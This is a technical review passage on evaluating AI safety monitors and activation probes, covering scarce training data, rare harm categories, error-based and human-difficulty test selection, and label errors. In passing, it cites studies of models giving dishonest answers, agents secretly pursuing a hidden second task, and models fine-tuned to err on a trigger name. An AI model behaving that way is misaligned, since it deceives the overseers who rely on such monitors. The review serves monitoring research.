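Scarcity in the training set is easier to study, because researchers can create it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether a developer who has seen only a few cases of misbehaviour can still train a useful probe. One task was to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations. The other was to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's activations on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

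The experiment compared two training sets for each probe, both with between 1 and 10 positive examples (spam or dishonest answers). One had an equal number of negative examples, and the other had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for MASK. The test sets were all balanced. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
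|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Tyagi and Heimersheim conclude that useful probes may be possible with very few positive examples if benign ones are plentiful. Having few positives still lowered recall, however. When they had a language model write enough spam to double the number of positives, recall rose by about 0.10, roughly the gain from doubling the real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, average performance got worse, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails.

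So scarcity weakened these probes without making them useless, but the set-up favoured them. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model itself classified correctly. More importantly, spam was rare only in training, and the few training examples came from the same collection as the test emails, so they were fairly typical of the spam the probe had to catch. Real misbehaviour may take a different form each time. When the test changed from emails to text messages, the extra negatives no longer helped recall.

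*TWGuard* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a text monitor for Taiwanese users. Training on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe content gave fewer false positives and slightly lower recall than training on balanced data.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and tested them on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Performance improved as the training set grew to 153,000 examples, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. But the smaller training sets drew equally on all 28 families of data, so the experiment measures the value of more examples from each family and can't show what happens when a family is missing.

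### Rare categories of harm

Removing whole categories from training tests this more directly. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a text monitor whose training data excluded four risk topics. It still caught prompts on three of them about as well as a version trained on all topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%, perhaps because a request for a book's full text has little in common with other harmful prompts.

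Other work compares common and rare categories without removing any. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested monitors against the safety policies of real platforms. On Instagram's policies, their average F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *SHARD* (2026) trained a classifier to sort prompts into five categories of harm, and its F1 ranged from 0.857 for "Privacy & Property" to 0.945 for "Harm & Misuse". Both papers suggest that the low-scoring categories had too few examples, but the categories may also differ in how clear their boundaries are. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap in chatbots' behaviour. After standard safety training, the chatbots gave harmful responses to 29.7% of prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% of prompts in the other categories.

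In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report both traffic and performance figures for OpenAI's moderation classifier of the time. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For a random classifier, it equals the share of harmful examples, so it is close to 0 for rare categories.

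| Category | Share of randomly sampled traffic | AUPRC, public training data | AUPRC, with synthetic and production data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.698 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.258 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.592 | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 0.417 | 0.843 |
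| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.621 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.393 | 0.851 |

With the full training data, the rank correlation between a category's share of traffic and its AUPRC is exactly zero. Hateful threats were the rarest category and among the easiest to detect, while harassment was eighteen times as common and nearly the hardest. These scores may be noisy, because the validation set had about 5,500 examples and a random sample of that size would contain about two hateful threats.

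The failure on self-harm came partly from the unfamiliar source of the text, although scarce training data also seems to have contributed. The AUPRC for self-harm rose about tenfold once the developers added more data. Markov and colleagues also raised it from 0.063 to 0.281 without new labelled examples, by using unlabelled production text to train the model to represent public and production text alike.

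Since rarity predicts difficulty poorly, a developer has to measure each category separately. *SORRY-Bench* does this with ten requests in each of its 44 categories. Ten is enough to expose a complete failure, but a monitor that misses 26% of a category still has about a 5% chance of catching all ten. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, a developer needs 59 examples, and the monitor has to catch all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a developer would have to label about 590,000 random messages to find 59 examples.

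## The case for testing on examples that models get wrong

Developers can build a test set by running one or more models on a large pool of labelled examples and keeping those they get wrong. This is more direct than looking for weaknesses among rare inputs, and it can also find weaknesses in common categories. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier detected harassment badly even though harassment was common, so a developer who looked only among rare inputs would have missed this weakness.

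Selecting test examples by error picks out failures directly, whereas selecting by distance or rarity relies on a guess about what makes an input difficult. Selecting by error can therefore reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to list. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) makes this argument about shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but not in general. Researchers usually remove shortcuts one at a time, so they can only remove the ones they have noticed.

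In the SNLI dataset, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. There is a well-known shortcut, because the wording of the second sentence often reveals the label. RoBERTa reached 72.0% accuracy from the second sentence alone, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Le Bras and colleagues then removed the examples that were easy for a reference model. They did not use this shortcut to decide which examples to remove, but RoBERTa's accuracy from the second sentence alone still fell to 48.5%.

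### Loss and margin

The usual measure of how badly a model does on an example is cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The margin is the raw score the model gives the correct label, before it converts scores to probabilities, minus the highest raw score of any other label. It is negative when the model prefers a wrong label. For a monitor with two labels, harmful and benign, the values are:

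| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.60 |

Loss and margin put examples in the same order when there are two labels, but can order them differently when there are more. If a monitor gives the correct category of harm a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 however the other 0.6 is distributed. The margin is 0.29 if two other categories get 0.3 each, but −0.39 if one gets 0.59 and the other 0.01. The monitor chooses the wrong category only in the second case.

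Neither measure takes the monitor's threshold into account. A monitor that flags prompts scoring above 0.95 will miss a harmful prompt that scores 0.9, although its loss is only 0.11, and will correctly pass a benign prompt with the same score, although its loss is 2.30. A developer who wants to find the failures that matter in use should therefore select examples by their distance from the threshold rather than by loss.

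### Choosing the models that select

The simplest way to find errors is to run the monitor under test and keep the examples it gets wrong. Another is to combine the predictions of a group of other models, called an ensemble. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used an ensemble to find difficult prompts in WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety prompts. They trained three small text classifiers on a tenth of the data, averaged the classifiers' predicted probabilities of harm for each remaining prompt, and kept the prompts with an average between 0.35 and 0.65. In the original dataset, 70.1% of these prompts are labeled adversarial.

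Selecting test examples by uncertainty rather than error doesn't depend on the recorded labels, but it leaves out confident mistakes. An average score of 0.02 on a harmful prompt is a worse failure than one of 0.45, yet this method would discard the lower-scoring prompt.

A developer can also look at how a model's predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability pₑ that a model gives to the correct label after each of E passes through the training data, or epochs. They then compute two numbers for each example:

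confidence μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²]

An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over five epochs has a confidence of 0.12 and a variability of 0.04, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call it hard to learn. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.29, and they call it ambiguous. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability.

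Swayamdipta and colleagues scored the model's training examples. For a test set, the developer can instead score held-out examples after every training epoch, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) does with SNLI.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering starts from the other end and removes the examples that a reference model finds easy. AFLite, the method that Le Bras and colleagues studied, works as follows:

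1. Train a reference model on a small part of the data, and use it to compute an embedding of every remaining example.
2. Divide the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and predict the labels in the other.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and compute the share of predictions that were right for each example.
4. Remove the examples with the highest shares, provided they are above a chosen cutoff.
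5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few examples exceed the cutoff or the dataset reaches its target size.

The classifiers in step 2 are typically linear. If the embeddings were a language model's activations, these classifiers would be probes, and the filter would keep the examples that simple probes get wrong.

Repeated filtering lowers accuracy more than a single pass does. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI once with a single model, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.1%. With the full procedure, it fell to 62.6%. The table shows accuracy in percent on SNLI before and after filtering with three reference models. ESIM is the weakest of them and RoBERTa the strongest.

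| Tested | Original data | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Only part of RoBERTa's 30-point drop comes from harder test examples. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data, and training on a random set of the same size as the filtered one lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. People also did 10.3 points worse on the examples left after filtering, so some of these are probably ambiguous, mislabelled or difficult for anyone.

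Some evidence suggests that the filter removes shortcuts and doesn't just collect bad examples. In a separate run, Le Bras and colleagues kept about a third of SNLI, trained RoBERTa on it, and tested the model on HANS, a dataset written to defeat shortcuts based on shared words and sentence structure. Accuracy on its three parts was 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. On several other tests, though, the two models differed little.

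### Circularity

The SNLI results also show the main weakness of selecting by error. BERT falls furthest behind RoBERTa on the examples selected using BERT itself. It trails by 1.3 points on the original data, 4.2 after filtering with ESIM, 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa, and 9.6 after filtering with BERT.

Suppose monitors A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and 40 of the misses are the same. On a test set of A's misses, A misses 100% and B misses 40%. On a test set of B's misses, the rates are reversed, although the monitors are equally good. Pooling the misses gives 160 conversations, of which each monitor misses 62.5%. The pooled set compares A and B fairly, but it favors a third monitor whose misses weren't used to build it. If that monitor also misses 100 of the 1,000 conversations and shares 40 misses with each of the others, it misses at most half of the pooled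 set.

Retraining creates the same illusion. If a new version of A fixes 30 of the 100 old misses and introduces 30 new ones, the miss rate on the old misses falls from 100% to 70%, but the overall miss rate stays the same.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They used each of 18 language models in turn as AFLite's reference model on four datasets, and tested all 18 on every filtered set. They removed examples only from the test data, so every model trained on the full training set.

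Stronger reference models produced harder tests. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering by the strongest model. When a model was tested on examples it had filtered itself, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. When Phang and colleagues excluded these cases, the ranking still changed with the choice of filter. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, a range so narrow that a few examples can change a model's rank. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the other two datasets, which asked multiple-choice questions about common sense.

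The penalty can occur even when the filter and the tested model are trained separately. Phang and colleagues trained both from the same pretrained model, and the tested model still fell in the rankings. Many monitors also share a base model. If a developer selects test examples with one classifier built on Llama, the test may be unfair to every other classifier built on Llama. The same could apply to probes that read the same model's activations.

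The remedy is to select examples using models that are outside the comparison and preferably unrelated to any model in it. Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied ensemble, and advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to build it. The selecting models can be weaker than the monitors under test, since filtering with ESIM, a weaker model than RoBERTa, still lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 13.7 points. Another option is to select by a measure other than model error, such as Godbole and Jia's likelihood scores, which did not put the model that produced them at a disadvantage.

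Phang and colleagues found a second problem, which an ensemble doesn't solve. Five people had labelled each test example in SNLI and MNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less the labellers agreed about the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous, or mislabelled.

### Label errors

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 examples in a test set have wrong labels. A monitor that answers those 20 correctly but gets 40 others wrong will appear to make 60 errors, a third of which are labeling errors. If the developer improves the monitor until it gets only 10 examples wrong, it will appear to make 30 errors, two thirds of which are labeling errors. Its true errors will have fallen by 75%, but its apparent errors by only 50%.

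Only 2% of the whole test set is mislabelled, but a hard set made of the monitor's apparent errors would be 33% mislabelled at first and 67% after the improvement. The problem therefore grows as monitors get better. Ranking examples by loss probably makes the problem worse. If a monitor gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the recorded label is the opposite, the loss is 4.61, which is higher than for most genuine mistakes.

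The calculation assumes that the monitor is right on every mislabelled example. A monitor may instead reproduce the wrong label, especially if its training data contains the same mistakes, and the test will then count a real error as a success. With m mislabelled examples, e true errors on the rest, and a share c of the mislabelled examples on which the monitor is right,

share of apparent errors that are label faults = cm / (cm + e).

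*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives an idea of c. It audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. A language model confirmed 191 wrong labels, and three other models disagreed with those labels 73% to 83% of the time. With c in that range, wrong labels would make up 27% to 29% of the apparent errors in the worked case, and 59% to 62% after the improvement. These values of c may be too high, because language models are more likely to find the labelling mistakes they can recognise. The count of 191 is also uncertain, since at least two of three auditing models confirmed only 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38.

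Examples that a model finds hard to learn are a good place to look for wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict label errors from confidence alone, then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels or the predictions. On SNLI, 76% of the examples the classifier flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the figures were 67% and 13%. A developer who fills a test set with hard-to-learn examples would therefore collect many that are mislabelled or ambiguous.

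### Label errors in safety datasets

Safety datasets contain many wrong labels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimated that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong in 11 datasets of toxic comments and unsafe conversations, ranging from about 2% to 15%. In one example, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, the chatbot replies that this can't be done legally, and the exchange is labelled unsafe. People didn't check all of these estimated errors. The method flags labels that differ from those of similar texts, which may include correctly labelled hard negatives.

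Labels change more often when people recheck difficult examples. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel the uncertain prompts from WildGuardMix, 27.5% of the labels changed between safe and harmful. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others, which suggests that disguised harmful requests were often originally labeled safe.

Some of the changed labels were contested rather than wrong, since most of the prompts had only one new annotator, a student who typically spent about a minute on each, and agreement between annotators was moderate. But the new labels were probably better on the whole, because replacing the old ones with them raised a trained monitor's F1 on other data from 0.800 to 0.811.

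Checks of apparent errors give similar figures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested an automated evaluator that judges whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The evaluator disagreed with the human label on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the original label, and agreed with the evaluator on 18 of them, or 21%. Those 18 were 16 of its 74 apparent misses and 2 of its 10 apparent false positives. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity question sets and found that the recorded answer was wrong in 23.8% of the checked cases where most models had agreed on a different answer. This is not the error rate of the question sets as a whole.

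Rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the monitor's score, because each changed label turns an apparent error into a success. It also misses cases where the monitor and the label are both wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) corrected two public safety datasets, starting from content that its own monitor had flagged against the label. It changed a label only when three people agreed with the monitor's reasoning, and reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. That standard is strict, but the reviewers could see the monitor's argument. A fairer check would hide the monitor's verdict, as *AI Security Leaderboard* did, and include a random sample of the cases where the monitor and the label agree.

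Other developers relabel everything. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection drawn from nine safety datasets. Three models labelled every conversation, and people decided the label when the models disagreed. This reserves human effort for the hard cases, but people won't notice a mistake that all three models make. Reviewers of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behaviour, still found labels to correct after automatic filtering. Two of them read every example, and a third settled their disagreements.

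Label errors can also ruin a comparison if they affect some models more than others. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* used automatic labels for whether each language model had refused a prompt. An audit found that the labelling errors differed between models, which made one comparison impossible to interpret for two of them.

### Telling the kinds of hardness apart

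A set of high-loss examples may contain label errors, genuine but unusual cases, and inputs that don't belong in the data at all. A developer should correct the first, keep the second and probably drop the third. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested whether existing scores can find each kind. They distinguish:

- Mislabelled examples. The wrong label may be random, may depend on the true label, or may depend on the example itself, as when someone reads a handwritten 1 as a 7.
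- Out-of-distribution examples, which come from outside the range of the original data. They may be near it, like a photograph with added noise, or far from it, like a photograph among handwritten digits.
- Atypical examples, which are valid but rare, such as an object seen from an unusual angle.

The researchers created hard examples of each kind in the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured how well 13 scoring methods identified them. With different models, datasets and proportions of hard examples, this came to more than 14,000 set-ups.

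| What the score measures | Methods |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label during training | Data Maps (dataset cartography), Data-IQ |
| Average margin during training | AUM |
| Average loss during training | Sample loss |
| How strongly, or how variably, the model's gradients respond to the example | GraNd, VoG |
| Size or pattern of the errors during training | EL2N, a trained noise detector |
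| How often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again | Forgetting scores |
| Estimated label noise, or how stable the predictions are | Cleanlab, ALLSH, Agreement |
| Distance from the average example with the same label | Prototypicality |

The methods based on probabilities or margins during training (Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM) were the best all-round detectors. ALLSH and Prototypicality were generally better at detecting changed inputs than wrong labels, although Prototypicality did very well when labelling errors depended on the example. GraNd was competitive when few examples were hard, but fell behind simpler methods when many were. All the methods generally got worse as the share of hard examples rose.

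Random label errors and far out-of-distribution examples were much easier to find than atypical examples and example-dependent label errors. The label errors in safety data seem to be the harder, example-dependent kind, since Ferrao and colleagues found more of them among disguised prompts. The experiments used images and, in a smaller set of tests, tabular data, so the rankings may not hold for conversations.

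Seedat and colleagues also ran each method several times on the same data. The scores based on probability, margin, loss or distance from the average example ranked the examples most consistently. A developer who used a less consistent score could get a noticeably different test set if they repeated the selection.

None of the methods can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Seedat and colleagues knew which examples were mislabelled or atypical because they had made them so. A developer with a list of high-loss prompts has only the scores, and both an example-dependent label error and a rare but valid attack can have a high loss. Someone has to read the prompts to tell them apart.

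## The case for testing on what people find difficult

A test set built from models' errors depends on which models the developer used, and it can be unfair to monitors that resemble them. Choosing examples that people find difficult avoids this dependence. For example, if only a trained chemist can tell whether a set of instructions would work, that stays true no matter which monitor the developer tests or how often they retrain it.

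The stronger argument is that the cases people find hard are where a monitor is most useful and where its training data is scarcest and least reliable. Monitors learn from labels that people supply or check, and people label easy cases more cheaply and accurately. A reviewer can see at once that a request for a phishing email is harmful, but may not notice that a coding agent has weakened the encryption in a change of 2,000 lines. If the monitor misses this too, probably nobody will catch it.

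Examples that people find difficult are awkward to test on because every test example needs a correct label. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Developers can pay several experts to label each example, but past some level of difficulty nobody can supply the correct label.

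### Hard to answer or hard to agree on

A question can be difficult because few people know the answer, or because informed people disagree about it. Whether a code change contains a backdoor has a definite answer that a good enough security engineer will find with enough time. But suppose a user asks for working code that exploits a vulnerability published yesterday, and says they need it to test their employer's servers. Two security engineers can agree on what the code does and how likely the user is to be lying, and still disagree about whether an assistant should write it.

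For questions with settled answers, researchers measure the expertise or effort that a correct answer takes. Hase and colleagues used six such measures:

- the school grade or level at which people learn to answer the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the cognitive skill it requires, on a scale from remembering to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
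- the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution

The paper adds a seventh measure based on loss, which averages the probability that several smaller models give to the correct answer. None of the seven records how long people take, although the paper lists time as a sign of difficulty. A monitor's developer could log the minutes that reviewers spend on each conversation, but would have to adjust for the conversation's length.

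For contested cases, the usual measure is how often annotators give different labels. Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare, because annotators who call nearly everything benign will mostly agree by chance. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of conversations. If each labels half the conversations harmful, they would disagree on 50% by chance, and α is 0.8. If each labels only 10% harmful, they would disagree on 18% by chance, and α drops to 0.44.

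α describes a whole dataset. To score a single example, developers look at how the votes split, and a handful of votes is a noisy guide. If 80% of people would call a prompt harmful, five annotators will be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time. *PluriHarms* collected far more votes than most datasets: *PluriHarms* (2026) has 100 people's ratings of each of 150 prompts, so it can separate how harmful people find a prompt from how much they disagree about it.

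### Difficult for whom?

Hase and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b, the main model they tested, became less accurate as difficulty rose on nearly all of their measures. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so two developers who both tested on "what people find difficult" could end up with quite different test sets.

Human difficulty is also a poor guide to what models find difficult. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. They used a model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

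probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the answers together.

Most human measures had little or no correlation with these difficulties. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in school mathematics problems. Even these measures were inconsistent, and the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems.

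These results support the claim that difficulty for people is independent of the monitor, at least for questions with settled answers. They also mean that a monitor may make few errors on such a test. That would reassure a developer who wants to know the error rate where people can't check the monitor's work, but a developer looking for failures to repair would need to look elsewhere.

### Training on easy cases

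If people can label only the easy cases reliably, a monitor's performance on hard ones depends on how well it generalises from easy training data. Hase and colleagues measured this by comparing three versions of a model on hard questions: one given easy training examples, one given hard training examples, and one given none. They report

gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard test questions. The table gives their results for Llama-2-70b with eight or ten training examples in its prompt.

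| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| School science (ARC) | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| School science (ARC) | Cognitive skill | 100% | ±20 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| Trivia that combines several facts (StrategyQA) | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
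| School mathematics (GSM8k) | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

The main result, that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap, is much better supported for school science than for the other datasets. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero. Recovery also fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

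Training on easy examples can recover most of the gain from training on hard ones and still leave a model that does poorly on hard questions. If accuracy on hard questions is 50% with no training, 59% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 90% of the gain, but the model still gets 41% of the hard questions wrong. A developer who trains on easy cases still needs a hard test set to measure that error rate.

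Hase and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-70b's activations, a set-up much like a probe's, and added label errors. Training on easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. If easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones for training, or better, a developer can save most of the scarce expert-labelled examples for the test set.

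Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by model-based difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains shrank with distance from the training bin, and some models became less accurate than before fine-tuning. Generalization failed both from easy to hard questions and from hard to easy. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

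Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated generalisation because it measured difficulty for humans. The questions that people find hardest include many that are easy for models, so moving from "easy" to "hard" may barely change the difficulty for the model. They also tested a wider range of tasks and used ten difficulty bins instead of two or three, which allows larger jumps. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though, since Hase and colleagues also found high recovery with their loss-based measure.

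The two studies also define success differently. Kordi and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and they leave out the bin it trained on, so their results don't show how much better a model would have done on hard questions if it had trained on them. On ARC they found almost no gain in any bin, which could mean that nothing transferred or that the model had nothing left to learn from the data. The earlier study used training on hard data as its standard, and by that measure easy data recovered nearly the whole gap on ARC.

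The training methods differ as well. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights of instruction-tuned models, which may have damaged their existing skills. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model and put examples in its prompt, trained a classifier on its activations, or made a small update to its weights. Because a probe leaves the underlying model unchanged, Hase and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to probes. A fully fine-tuned text monitor is closer to the models in Kordi and colleagues' later study.

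### Probes on "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They examined whether a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

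The easiest quarter of each dataset counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For arithmetic, difficulty depended on the size of the numbers. Questions about cities counted as harder if the city had a smaller population, and questions about authors counted as harder if the book had fewer ratings on Goodreads. For the other three datasets, difficulty was the average loss of the Pythia family of language models.

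The main experiment combined two changes between training and testing:

1. Train a probe on each layer's activations, using only easy questions in Alice's contexts.
2. Choose the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on held-out questions of the same type. Later layers sometimes track what the model is about to output instead of the truth.
3. Test that layer's probe on hard questions in Bob's contexts.

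The best probe design read the activations twice, once after each possible answer. Trained on easy questions, it reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the easy-trained probe recovered 75% of the gap between them. The same design recovered 89% when the training and test questions both covered the full range of difficulty and only the name changed.

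The average conceals a lot of variation. Recovery was 92% for film and product sentiment, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

 

None of these measures came from people's ratings, and Mallen and colleagues warn against treating them as measures of human difficulty. Most of them modestly predicted how well the models did, but city population did not. The experiment therefore shows that probes can generalise to questions that are harder in some respects, but only suggests that they would generalise to questions that people can't answer. An AUROC of 0.79 would also usually mean poor recall at the low false positive rates that production monitors need.

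In a second experiment, Mallen and colleagues looked for unusual activations instead of correct answers. They fitted a detector to easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. Because this test compared hard questions only with other hard questions, it doesn't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would flag honest answers to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

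### Where people disagree, classifiers make more errors

Direct evidence on contested examples comes from content moderation. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five people label each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not, and discarded the work of careless annotators. They then tested a BERT-based classifier on tweets with different levels of annotator agreement. They also relabelled part of the test set from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, and rescored 81 of the submissions.

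| Vote among five annotators | F1 of the BERT classifier | Average F1 of the competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

These systems are old, but later studies found the same pattern. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports the same decline for several models on the same tweets. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found it in 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models and three PhD students labelled the same political texts, taken from 14 published studies. In the studies where the students agreed most, the models' average agreement with one student was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed.

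Part of the decline comes from the labels, not the classifiers. Suppose 60% of people would call a tweet offensive. When five annotators split three to two on it, their majority has only a 60% chance of matching the wider one. A classifier that always sided with the wider majority would therefore appear wrong on 40% of such tweets. But the narrow votes still carry some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets with three-to-two votes, its F1 was 0.639, and replacing those labels with random ones lowered it to 0.505.

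Contested examples are also less independent of models than questions that need expertise. Leonardelli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between agreement among five classifiers and agreement among five annotators. The borderline safety prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected using classifiers divided people too. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.55. Developers can use this overlap to find contested cases with less human labeling, by sending people the examples on which several models disagree. But they then lose much of the independence from models that made human difficulty an attractive criterion.

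Some of the disagreement in real moderation records comes from a monitor's own errors. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, all from before December 2022. Moderators disputed about one case in seven, often over trolling and other conduct where the user's intent was unclear, and language models did worse on disputed cases. But almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated moderator. When a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, the person had usually restored a comment that the bot had removed. A developer who treated all the disputed cases as disagreements between people would excuse many plain false positives.

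### When the test is of the policy

A monitor can only be right or wrong about a contested example if the policy says what the answer should be. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- Annotators make mistakes, for example by judging the user's prompt when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality checks help with this.
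- The policy is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" may not say whether a teacher can quote it. Someone has to rewrite the policy.
- Annotators hold different values. The developer then has to decide whose view the policy should follow, and no rewording can avoid that choice.

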